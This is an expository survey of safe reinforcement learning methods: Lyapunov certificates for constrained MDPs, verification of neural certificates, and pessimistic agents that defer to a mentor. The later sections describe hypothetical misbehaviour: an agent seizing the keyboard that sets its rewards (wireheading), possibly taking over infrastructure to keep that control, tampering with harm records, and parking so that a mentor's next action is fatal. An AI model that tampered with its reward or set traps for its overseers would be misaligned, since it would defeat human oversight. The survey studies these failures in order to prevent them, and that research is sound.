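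The setting is a constrained MDP in which every run ends after a limited number of steps. Each state x has a harm cost d(x), and the expected total harm from the starting state x₀ must not exceed a budget d₀. The method needs a baseline policy π_B that already meets the budget. A function L is a Lyapunov function for this baseline if it is never negative, is zero once the run has ended, satisfies L(x₀) ≤ d₀, and satisfies the following inequality in every other state:

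d(x) + E[L(next state) | π_B] ≤ L(x)

L(x) acts as a limit on the expected harm from state x onward. The harm in x plus the expected value of L at the next state must not exceed L(x).

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state also meets the budget. In the starting state, the inequality means that L(x₀) is at least d(x₀) plus the expected value of L one step later. Applying it again at each later step shows that L(x₀) is at least the expected total harm over the run. Since L(x₀) is at most d₀, so is the expected total harm. The agent can therefore meet a limit on the whole run by obeying a separate rule in each state.

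The simplest choice for L(x) is the baseline's own expected future harm, but this leaves a new policy little freedom, so the method adds slack to the allowance. Suppose a rover's baseline policy averages two rock scrapes and 30 steps per run, and the budget is five scrapes. Spreading the three unused scrapes evenly over the 30 steps gives a slack of 0.1 per step. In each state, the new policy may exceed the baseline's expected allowance by at most that much.

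At a fork, for instance, the baseline's road might lead to a state with L = 1.0 and a shortcut to one with L = 1.4. Always taking the shortcut would exceed the limit by 0.3, but the rover may take it up to a quarter of the time, because that raises the expected value of L by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, the most the limit allows.

In safe policy iteration, one of the algorithms in the paper, each improved policy becomes the baseline for the next iteration. Every policy in the sequence meets the budget, and none performs worse than the one before. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are known.

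The permitted policies may still not include an optimal one. The paper proves that they do if the baseline is close enough to optimal, but the condition is extremely strict. In the main experimental setting, runs last up to 200 steps and the budget is 5. Even if the baseline causes no harm, its action probabilities can differ from the optimal policy's by at most one part in 16,000 in any state. If both policies are deterministic, they must be identical. Chow and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. A follow-up for continuous actions, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), restates the same condition.

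### Results on a grid of obstacles

In the experiments, an agent had to cross a 25 by 25 grid to reach a goal. It could move through obstacles, but each step on one added 1 to its harm cost. It slipped to a random neighbouring cell on 5% of moves.

When the algorithms were given the transition probabilities, safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. Four methods that were more cautious also stayed within the budget but hardly improved on the baseline. The usual alternative, the Lagrangian method, subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward and guarantees safety only after it has converged. It came close to the best possible reward in most settings but began to exceed the budget as obstacles became denser.

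Chow and colleagues then tested versions that learn without a known model, using neural networks to estimate future harm and the remaining length of the run. Once these versions had found a safe policy, all their later policies were also safe. However, they started from a randomised baseline, so the experiments did not test the theorem's guarantee of safety from the first step. The networks' errors also have no proven bound, and the guarantee holds only to the extent that their estimates are accurate.

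### Expected harm and staying in a region

Berkenkamp and colleagues' method requires v to decrease at every step the policy takes, so a system with a correct certificate never leaves its region. In Chow and colleagues' method, L only has to decrease on average. The rover's expected future harm rises when it takes the shortcut, but it stays within its budget on average because it takes the safer road on other runs.

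Like the earlier limit on scraped rocks, a budget of five obstacle visits does not limit the chance of hitting at least one obstacle. In an appendix, Chow and colleagues show how to make the budget limit that chance. They add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already entered a hazard, and count only the first entry. The expected cost is then the probability of ever entering a hazard, so a budget of 0.01 gives a whole-run guarantee with δ = 1%. The baseline must also meet this stricter limit. The experiments used budgets of 1 and 5.

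The probabilities also have different sources. In the region-of-attraction method, the dynamics are deterministic, and δ covers the risk that noisy data have made the model inaccurate. If the certificate is valid, the policy is safe on every run. The budget method with known transition probabilities has no such risk, and any remaining harm comes from randomness in the environment and in the agent's own choices. An agent that must learn a random environment faces both kinds of risk.

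### Returnability

In a finite MDP, the counterpart of a region of attraction is the set of states from which the agent can return to where it started. Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* and Turchetta and colleagues' work on finite MDPs with Gaussian processes both use such sets. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that both methods need an accurate probabilistic model of the system.

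A computer can find these returnable states by starting a list with the agent's base, then repeatedly adding any state from which a safe action is certain to lead to a state already on the list.

If each action always has the same result, this procedure produces a Lyapunov function v, the smallest number of safe steps needed to return to the base. It is zero at the base and falls by one on every step of the shortest safe route. States with no safe route to the base have no finite value, so they lie outside every level set.

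### Who supplies the function and the first policy

Finding a Lyapunov function is often the hardest part. For a mechanical system, its energy is a good candidate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that engineers usually build these functions by hand from the physics of the particular system. No general recipe exists for nonlinear systems, according to Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*. They give a two-variable example:

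dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

From any starting point, x₂ decays to zero and x₁ follows. Yet Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system over the whole plane. An engineer who tried only polynomials might wrongly conclude that the system is unstable.

A badly chosen v does not by itself endanger the system, because it fails the check and the certified region stays small. A wrong error bound is more dangerous. If the engineer believes the rover's steering error is at most 0.1|x|, but away from the centre it is really 0.25|x|, the certificate guarantees that v falls while the rover's distance from the centre grows by 5% per step. Starting half a metre from the centre, the rover would be 5.7 metres away after 50 steps.

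An engineer can design the first policy with the prior model, since most models are accurate near the target. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper on learning with a fixed policy, gives a condition under which this works. The real system is stable near the target if the prior model is stable there and the model error and its slope are both zero at the target.

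The target must also be a resting point of the real system. Suppose the rover's next position is 0.8x + b, where b is an unknown constant between −0.1 and 0.1. A rover 0.3 metres from the centre could move to 0.34 metres away, so v may rise. If b is 0.1, the rover settles 0.5 metres from the centre. The engineer can still prove the weaker result that v falls whenever the rover is more than half a metre from the centre, and that a rover within half a metre stays within that distance. The 2016 paper likewise notes that without a known resting point, an engineer could at most hope to show that the system stays within bounds.

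For the budget method, Chow and colleagues suggest starting with the policy that causes the least expected harm. Calculating this policy is possible when the transition probabilities are known. In an unfamiliar environment, finding it requires information about which actions are harmful, which is what the agent was supposed to learn safely. If the initial policy exceeds the budget, there is no slack to distribute and the guarantee does not apply.

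### How the cost of checking grows

The grid check is feasible for a pendulum but not for most robots. The algorithm measures distance by adding up the differences in all the state variables, so a grid cell of the same width reaches further from its centre as the number of variables grows. To keep the same τ, the cells have to get narrower and there are more directions to cover. If every variable ranges from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.01, the number of cells is:

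| State variables | Cells per variable | Total cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 300 | about 730 trillion |

A flying drone has at least twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation.

The check does not have to run in real time, so speed is not the main difficulty. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the system can run safely on its last certified policy for as long as the check takes. They suggest a grid that is fine only where necessary. Later verification methods work in a similar way.

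### What neural certificates verify

In much recent work, the Lyapunov function is itself a neural network, trained until it satisfies the Lyapunov conditions at many sampled states. This proves nothing about the states in between, so a separate program, a verifier, has to check the whole region. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, that state goes into the training data and the process repeats until no counterexample is left.

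Many verifiers use branch and bound, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. The verifier calculates a conservative bound on a quantity, such as the change in v, over a whole box of states. If the bound rules out a violation, that one calculation certifies the entire box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats this on each part until it has certified them all or found a counterexample. Unlike a uniform grid, this method can cover easy areas with a few large boxes.

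Verification is still the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions, according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026). Simple interval bounds are often too loose to be useful over a large region, and logic-based solvers scale poorly. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports a verification method 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, until then the most common tool for the task, but it could formally verify only systems with up to six state variables.

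*Hyperlyve* uses ReLU networks, whose units output either zero or a linear function of their input. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided regions, and its output is linear within each one. A linear function has its lowest value at a corner of the region, so the program only needs to check the corners to show that v is positive. The slope of v is constant within a region, so to check that v falls, the program only has to bound the system's own equations. Many processors can work on different regions at the same time.

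Yarbrough and colleagues compared the program with several others, including an existing tool called Fossil, with a limit of one hour per run. These are the average times for successful runs:

| System | State variables | Hyperlyve | Fossil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 11 seconds | 703 seconds |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 43 seconds | over an hour |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3,194 seconds | over an hour |
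| Epidemic in a network of 5 nodes | 5 | 10 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Epidemic in a network of 10 nodes | 10 | 77 seconds | over an hour |

Running time does not depend only on the number of variables, since the robot arm took about 40 times as long as an epidemic model with more than twice as many. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The program also leaves out a box extending 0.000001 units in each direction from the target, because rounding errors make the check unreliable there. As with the grid check, v is too close to zero in this region for the computer to confirm that it falls.

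These proofs cover only the equations the engineer wrote down. The pendulum in the table has an exact mass, length and friction, and its certificate may not hold for other values. If the engineer enters 0.8x as the rover's next position, a verifier will correctly certify v = x², however large the real steering error is. A learning agent needs v to decrease under every version of the dynamics consistent with its data. Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid check tests for this using the upper confidence bound, but only for systems with few state variables. A neural verifier could do the same if it bounded the change in v over the model's range of uncertainty. It would then depend on the same assumptions about smoothness and noise as the Gaussian process, and a wider range of possible dynamics would shrink the certified region.

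## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter extend the worst-case reasoning behind Lyapunov certificates to environments that need not have a recognisable state, smooth dynamics or a target. Their pessimistic agent also needs no definition of catastrophe, whereas SafeOpt has to measure a safety function after every test and the budget method of Chow and colleagues needs a harm cost for every state. Designers cannot list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so the agent avoids causing things that have never happened before.

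The agent can consult a mentor. In a simple environment, it could copy the mentor, taking an action only if the mentor had already taken it in the same state. This would rarely help in a complex environment, where the agent would hardly ever see exactly the same state twice. If the environment also changes over time, an action that was safe for the mentor last month may be dangerous now.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

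The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, meaning they can be numbered in a list, which may be infinite. A world-model gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. Each world-model ν has a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every step.

The theorems assume that the true environment, μ, is in the set. This is a weak assumption if the set is large enough, and the set of all world-models that a computer program can simulate is countable.

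A parameter β between 0 and 1 controls how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent ranks the world-models by their current weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest value in any of these top models, and the agent chooses the policy for which this is highest:

choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π, ν) over all ν in the top set

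V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in world ν from the present history onward, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a rover can take a familiar road or an unexplored canyon, and it has four world-models:

| World-model | Weight | Value of the road | Value of the canyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
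| D | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over all four models, which gives 0.49 for the road and 0.745 for the canyon, so it takes the canyon. With β = 0.8, the top set contains only A and B, and the pessimistic agent also takes the canyon, because the canyon's worst value is 0.70. With β = 0.9, the set also includes C, which lowers the canyon's worst value to 0.30. The road's worst value is 0.45, so the agent stays on the road.

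The weights determine which models are in the set, but all models in the set count equally. *Safety cases for Pessimism* likens the worst-case model to one chosen by an adversary who wants the agent to do badly but must still explain the data.

If the true environment is in the top set, the agent's policy is worth at least its pessimistic value. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule that person, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is never lower than the correct member's prediction. When members are not equally credible, Bengio and colleagues look for the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm, instead of using β as a cutoff.

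The agent ignores the least likely models because almost any action could end badly in some conceivable world. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. An earlier agent by Sunehag and Hutter encouraged exploration by planning for the best case in a set of models. Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst case, which discourages exploration, so it needs a mentor to explore for it.

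### When the agent asks

The agent also has a countable set of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates their weights only on steps where the mentor chose the action. On each step, it does the following:

1. Find the top set of world-models and the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Call that value Y.
2. If Y is 0, ask the mentor to choose the action.
3. Otherwise, pick one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their current weights. Let X be the value of that mentor-model's policy in that world-model.
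4. Draw a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
5. If X is greater than Y + Z, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the action the pessimistic policy recommends.

With β = 0.9, the rover's Y is 0.45. Suppose it is certain that the mentor would take the canyon. If it draws world-model A, X is 0.90, and it asks the mentor only when Z is below 0.45, which has a probability of 22.5%. If it draws B, the probability of asking is 12.5%. If it draws C or D, it never asks, because the mentor's plan looks worse than the road. Over all four models, the rover asks about 17% of the time.

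Suppose the rover asks the mentor, who drives safely into the canyon. If this outcome had a probability of 95% under A and B, 50% under C and 10% under D, the combined weight of A and B rises from 85% to about 94%. A and B alone now make up the top set. If the values in the table still hold, the canyon's pessimistic value is 0.70, and the rover can continue through the canyon without help.

The noise Z can be arbitrarily small, so the agent has some chance of asking whenever the mentor seems to have even a slight advantage. Z can also be greater than 1, and X and Y never differ by more than 1, so the agent has some chance of acting for itself unless Y is 0.

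Cohen and Hutter require every real reward to be at least some fixed amount above zero, although the agent still considers zero possible. As the agent learns, its pessimistic value approaches the true value of its policy, which cannot be zero. Step 2 therefore leads to only finitely many queries with probability 1.

### Matching the mentor

With probability 1, for any margin, however small, the value of the pessimistic agent's policy eventually stays no more than that margin below the value of the mentor's policy. The probability that the agent asks the mentor also approaches zero over time.

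The proof starts from the fact that, if the true environment has positive prior weight, each world-model in a Bayesian mixture either comes to predict as accurately as the true environment or loses its weight. The models in the top set therefore all come to make accurate predictions about the results of the actions the agent actually takes.

Suppose the mentor's policy were better by some fixed amount at infinitely many times. The weights of the true world-model and the true mentor-model never approach zero, so at each of those times the agent has at least some fixed chance of drawing both and asking the mentor. It therefore sees the results of the mentor's actions repeatedly, and its top models come to predict what those actions earn over the next k steps.

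If the mentor's advantage came within those k steps, copying the mentor for k steps would have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's own policy. That is impossible because the agent's policy has the highest pessimistic value, so the advantage must come more than k steps ahead. This is true for every k, but discounting makes distant rewards count for very little. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 500 steps ahead contribute at most 0.7% of the maximum value. For a large enough k, the remaining rewards are too small to produce the supposed advantage, so it cannot exist.

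Once the mentor has no lasting advantage, X exceeds Y by less and less, and Z is rarely small enough to trigger a query.

Neither result includes a timescale. Cohen and Hutter note that nobody had found finite-time performance bounds for agents in environments this general. The total number of queries may also be unbounded, even though the query probability approaches zero. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the agent would query the mentor about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million.

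The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent already stuck in a trap would pass it. Protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

### Events without precedent

An event E is any set of histories that end with an action, and it happens when the agent's history becomes one of them. An event can be defined by an action's likely consequences. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an action that will probably send an email to the White House. The theorem can therefore cover a catastrophe whose effects appear only later.

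The theorem has one technical condition: a program must be able to check, within certain limits on time and memory, whether E has happened. The agent's set of world-models contains every model that a program can run within similar limits. A model that also checks for E at every step must still stay within those limits, so the limit on each check is stricter. If the model may use f(t) units of time up to step t, each of the t checks may use only about f(t)/t.

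The theorem sets a lower limit on the probability that, over its entire life, the agent never causes E for the first time by an action of its own:

P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment, and c_E is a constant that is smaller for more complicated events. The probability approaches 1 as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter call this the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. If the mentor never causes E either, E probably never happens.

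The proof uses an imaginary environment, μ_E, that is identical to the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward from then on.

1. The agent's set of world-models contains μ_E, because a program can run μ and check for E within the limits. It therefore has a positive prior weight. The constant c_E is this weight divided by the weight of μ.
2. No observation can count against μ_E before E happens. Until then, μ and μ_E assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number. The weight of μ_E is always c_E times the weight of μ.
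3. The weight of μ is unlikely to fall far. Its inverse, 1 divided by the weight, is a martingale, so by the inequality behind the gambler's-ruin argument, the probability that the weight ever falls to w(μ)/c or below is at most 1/c.
4. As long as the weight of μ_E is greater than 1 − β, it must be in the top set, because the models outside the set have a total weight of less than 1 − β.
5. While μ_E is in the top set, any policy that causes E on the next step has a pessimistic value of zero. If some other policy has a positive value, the agent chooses that one. If none does, Y is 0 and the agent asks the mentor. In neither case does the agent cause E itself.

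A small example illustrates the third step. Suppose the agent has two models of a coin, each with a weight of 0.5. Heads has a probability of 80% in the true model and 50% in the other. The inverse weight of the true model is 2. After heads, its weight is 0.615 and the inverse is 1.625. After tails, its weight is 0.286 and the inverse is 3.5. Since heads comes up 80% of the time, the expected inverse is 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2, the same as before the toss. A run of misleading tosses can lower the true model's weight, but the chance that it ever falls to 0.005 is at most 1%.

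### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the true environment μ has a prior weight of 0.001, c_E is 0.0001, and the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure. With at least 99% probability, the weight of μ always stays above 0.001/100 = 0.00001. The weight of μ_E then stays above 0.0001 times that, or one billionth. For μ_E to be in the top set, the set may leave out at most this fraction of the total weight, so 1 − β can be at most one billionth.

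The requirement is less strict if the mentor acts alone at first. The agent can then update its weights on the data from this period and use them as its prior. If this raises w(μ) to 0.5, 1 − β can be as high as 0.0000005, or five in ten million. The constant c_E stays the same as long as E does not happen during this period.

This may not take long if the other models make poor predictions. If every observation is 1.5 times as probable under μ as under the other models combined, 18 observations are enough to raise the weight of μ from 0.001 to more than 0.5. But this data cannot reduce the weight, relative to μ, of μ_E or any other model that copies the truth until some event that has not happened yet. If these copies started with the same total weight as μ, the weight of μ could not rise above 0.5 until at least one of them was refuted.

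The value of c_E depends on the prior. A common prior halves a model's weight for every additional bit in its program. With that prior, c_E = 0.0001 means the check for E adds about 13 bits. Each further bit halves c_E and therefore the largest acceptable value of 1 − β.

Designers need a lower bound on c_E, which amounts to a limit on how complicated the catastrophe can be, but they do not need to describe the catastrophe itself. For a fixed β, the theorem gives no useful bound for events that are too complicated. For ten events with a 1% bound each, the chance that the agent is the first to cause any of them is at most 10%.

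The theorem's guarantee holds for the whole run in the true environment. However, like a guarantee averaged over possible worlds, it gives no bound if the prior weight of that environment is too low for the chosen β.

The theorem covers E only until it first happens. If the mentor drives the rover off a small ledge, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. "Driving off a ledge for the second time" and "driving off a ledge more than two metres high" are new events, but each takes a slightly longer program to describe and so has a smaller c_E.

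### A keyboard and a satisfied operator

Much less pessimism may be enough to avoid some bad plans. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose operators judge its work and type its rewards on a keyboard. The data so far fit both a world-model in which the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and one in which it depends only on which keys somebody presses.

Under the keyboard model, the best plan is to seize the keyboard and enter the maximum reward forever. This is "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try it just to find out which model is correct. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set values seizing the keyboard at no more than its value under the satisfaction model, which is presumably low because the operators would object.

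If the satisfaction model has a weight of 0.2 and the keyboard model has 0.7, any β of at least 0.7 puts both in the top set. That threshold is far below the 0.999999999 in the earlier calculation. However, the theorem does not guarantee the satisfaction model such a high weight. Cohen and Hutter describe the argument as informal and say that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones.

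The safety theorem implies that, with the same probability as before, no policy has a positive pessimistic value at the moment it causes an unprecedented event. The agent therefore has no reason to cause such an event as a way to get more reward.

### Actions the mentor would never take

Designers can also define E as "the agent takes an action that the mentor had no chance of taking". The mentor can never cause this event. If a program can recognise it within the limits, the safety theorem applies, and the probability that the agent ever takes such an action approaches zero as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter call this corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". The 2024 paper with a similar title uses another copy-until-E construction to show that keeping an agent close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person does not give the same protection.

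The corollary rules out only actions that the mentor has exactly zero probability of taking. If a tired mentor would press the wrong button once in a million times, the corollary does not rule out the agent pressing it every time. It also requires the mentor's forbidden actions to be computable within the limits, which is hard to verify for a human mentor.

### The coin-flip mentor

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether a very pessimistic agent must become a copy of its mentor, and found a counterexample. In it, the two available actions are heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so it earns 0.75 per step on average.

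For every β below 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, with probability 1. The proof uses the result that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor from every point in time. Suppose the agent has just chosen tails and then alternates between heads and tails. Because later rewards count for less, starting with tails makes this sequence worth slightly less than 0.75. The agent therefore has to choose extra heads after some of its tails to do as well as the mentor.

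With γ = 0.99, the proof guarantees that the agent chooses heads only about 50.07% of the time or more, which raises the average reward from 0.75 to at least about 0.7503. The agent may do much better, and always choosing heads would earn 1 per step.

An observer can detect even a difference this small over a long enough run. For example, an observer might start out undecided between a fair coin and one with a slight bias towards heads. If the mentor makes every toss, the observer has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% certain of the bias. If the pessimistic agent is in charge, the observer becomes 99% certain of the bias with probability 1, provided the suspected bias is small enough.

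Reaching this certainty is itself an unprecedented event, and it is easy to compute. By the safety theorem, an agent with β close enough to 1 will probably not be the first to cause it. Since the event is certain to happen, the mentor probably causes it first. The agent brings the observer close to 99% certainty and then avoids the last step, until the mentor's coin lands on heads during some query.

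The mentor in this example would almost certainly never have caused the event alone. Designers can conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen only if the mentor would avoid it even in situations that the agent has created. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) raises this problem for a later agent with several mentors, since each mentor has to act in situations that result from what the agent and the other mentors have done.

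The coin-flip example is also the only formal case in Cohen and Hutter's paper where the agent outperforms its mentor. This matters because an agent that simply imitated the mentor could also be expected to match the mentor and ask less and less often. In *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) developed such an imitator, with a guarantee that if an event's probability has an upper limit when the demonstrator acts, it also has an upper limit when the imitator acts.

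Cohen and Hutter argue informally for the pessimistic agent in more complex environments. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit any pattern that is more than 99% likely to be real given its data, and they suspect that people very often overlook such patterns. This argument is less persuasive at the values of β in the safety calculation, where a pattern would have to be almost certain to be real.

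### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's simpler agent maximises an ordinary Bayesian average instead of a worst case. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number. Experience makes the agent confident that rewards will stay above zero in familiar situations, but in a new kind of situation it still gives some weight to models that predict −L from then on.

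If the agent assigns probability p to receiving a reward of −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or lower. With L = 1,999, a probability of 0.1% is enough to make it defer. The name "golden handcuffs" refers to an agent that already expects nearly the highest possible reward, so it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

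The agent also lets a mentor take over at random to learn from the mentor's strategies. At step t, it starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), lasting (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of time under random mentor control slowly approaches zero. With γ = 0.99, it is about 70% around step one million and 4% around step one trillion. The agent also hands over control for safety, in expectation on at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)) steps, however long it runs. For L = 1,999 and w(μ) = 0.001, this limit is about 1.4 million steps.

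The agent needs more mentoring than Cohen and Hutter's, but it has a bound on how fast it learns, which theirs lacks. For any ε > 0, the expected number of steps among the first T on which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). This excludes mentors the agent almost never consults. As before, both values are measured from the agent's present position.

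The safety result has no failure probability. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has. Unlike the 2020 bound, this condition does not contain w(μ), so the required L does not grow with the complexity of the true environment. It does grow with the complexity of the event, doubling with each additional bit of K(E).

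A higher L also extends the protection beyond the first occurrence of E. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent's own policy cannot cause E until E has happened at least 36 times.

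## The price of pessimism and attempts to make it computable

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem holds without a definition of catastrophe but requires a special set of world-models and a β extremely close to 1. Later researchers have tried to relax these requirements, usually by giving up either the pursuit of reward or part of the guarantee.

### If the true world is not on the list

The assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's world-models is easy to accept if the set of models contains every computable world, but no computer could work with such a set. A set small enough for a real computer will almost certainly leave out the true environment. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) make a similar assumption about a human demonstrator and concede that it is often unrealistic, because a computer model never matches a person exactly.

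The safety proof can sometimes do without this assumption. It needs a model that copies a plausible world until event E and then gives zero reward forever. Cohen and Hutter note that the theorem extends to other sets that contain such copies. Suppose a set has 1,000 models, plus a copy of each with 0.0001 times the weight of its original. The weights add up to 1, so at any moment at least one original has a weight of about 0.001 or more, and its copy has a weight of at least about 0.0000001. If 1 − β is smaller than that, the top set always includes a copy until E happens, so the agent is never the first to cause E. This holds even if all 1,000 models are wrong, as long as none of them gives zero probability to what the agent observes.

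The argument fails for an infinite set of models, because the weight can keep moving to new models and no single model has to keep a fixed share. It also doesn't show that the agent will earn as much reward as its mentor. Some events, such as "the rover drives onto ice that will break", are recognisable only to a program that has detailed information about the world. If no program within the limits can identify which ice will break, the set contains no copy for that event.

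### Complicated catastrophes

c_E halves with every extra bit in the check, so a check of 1,000 bits (125 bytes of code) makes c_E about 10^−301. Even if the true model already has a weight of 0.5, keeping the chance of failure to at most 1% then requires 1 − β to be below 10^−303. An agent this pessimistic would consider almost every conceivable disaster and would rarely act without its mentor.

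A simple event often comes before a complicated one. Describing every dangerous cliff on Mars takes a long program, but "the rover leaves the rectangle where the mentor has driven" takes only four coordinates. If the agent always waits for the mentor to leave the rectangle first, it cannot drive off a cliff outside the rectangle before then. Ebtekar and Cohen use this idea in their definition of novelty, which measures how new a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and stops at exactly that moment. The catastrophe can be complicated, as long as a short program could identify the moment when it would happen.

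Designers also want protection against more than one catastrophe. The proof supports a single 1% bound on the probability of failure across 8,000 events together, provided that β is high enough for the most complicated of them. Adding up a separate 1% for each event would give a useless total. The single bound is possible because the only random step in the proof is whether the weight of the true model falls too low. If that weight always stays above (1 − β)/c, the agent respects precedent for every event with c_E of at least c.

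### Everything is new under some description

An agent that refused to do anything unprecedented in any respect could not act at all, because every action is the first to be taken at its exact time and with its exact history.

A fixed β prevents total paralysis because the theorem covers only events whose copies have enough weight. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than 1/(1 − β) models can have a weight above 1 − β at any moment. The agent can therefore ignore most of the odd descriptions that make an ordinary action look new.

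However, only simple events have enough weight, and simple events need not be dangerous. Let E be "the agent acts at step 1,000,000", which a very short program can check. Every possible action at that step causes E, so if the copy for E is in the top set, every plan has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent has to ask its mentor. The agent also asks more often as that step approaches. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.5 per step, every plan has a pessimistic value of at most about 0.05 ten steps before step 1,000,000. If the mentor could also earn 0.5 per step and the noise Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks about 23% of the time at that point. The false alarm ends when the agent gets a positive reward after step 1,000,000, which refutes the copy.

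The minimum length of a program also depends on the programming language. Built-in arithmetic shortens programs that describe events about step numbers, and built-in physics would shorten those that describe falls and collisions. Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing a language.

### Setting up the mentor to fail

The theorem does not cover steps on which the mentor acts. If the rover parks at the edge of a cliff, facing outwards, and then asks for help, a mentor who always starts by driving forward would cause the catastrophe without violating the theorem.

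Designers can partly answer this by applying the theorem to an earlier event, the rover parking where the mentor's usual action would be fatal. The agent's own action causes this event, so the theorem covers it if the event is simple enough. But recognising the event requires a model of both the cliff and the mentor's habits, which makes c_E smaller.

The agent also has no particular incentive to set such a trap, because it values each plan as if it would carry out the whole plan alone and does not account for the mentor's next action. For the same reason, it has no incentive to avoid leaving the mentor in a dangerous position.

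### How long learning takes

Cohen and Hutter's agent has no proven learning rate. Ebtekar and Cohen prove one for their "golden handcuffs" agent, but its constants are enormous. Their theorem bounds the sum, over T steps, of the squared gap between the values of the best mentor's policy and the agent's policy. No gap can exceed 1, so the sum is always at most T, and the theorem is informative only once its bound falls below T.

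With one mentor, γ = 0.99, L = 1,999 and a prior weight of 0.001 for the true environment, this takes about 2.4 × 10^24 steps, or about 77 billion years at a million steps per second. The agent might learn much faster than the theorem guarantees. The largest term in the limit is proportional to L² × T^(2/3), so the required number of steps grows with the sixth power of L. Protecting against an event that takes one more bit to describe doubles L, which multiplies the number of steps by 64.

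### Tampering with the reward

Much depends on whether the keyboard argument is correct and a pessimistic agent would leave its reward channel alone. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent might have to take control of all existing infrastructure to keep permanent control of its reward, though they do not claim to have settled the question.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al.) gives a more formal version, which compares two theories about the data an AI system receives on harm. In one theory the data show when harm has occurred, and in the other they show when harm has been recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same and the system remains as uncertain between them as it was at the start, however much accurate data it receives.

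A system that considers both theories can still avoid tampering if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, but this protection applies only to the first instance. Suppose a rover crushes a sample and its broken sensor reports no damage. If that report had a probability of 1% under the first theory and 99% under the second, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the second theory, in which only records matter.

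### Copying the mentor instead of planning

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models, and they hope that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning will make pessimism practical too. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* takes a more direct approach by removing the reward. Its agent only has to act as a human demonstrator would, so it doesn't need to model the environment or plan ahead.

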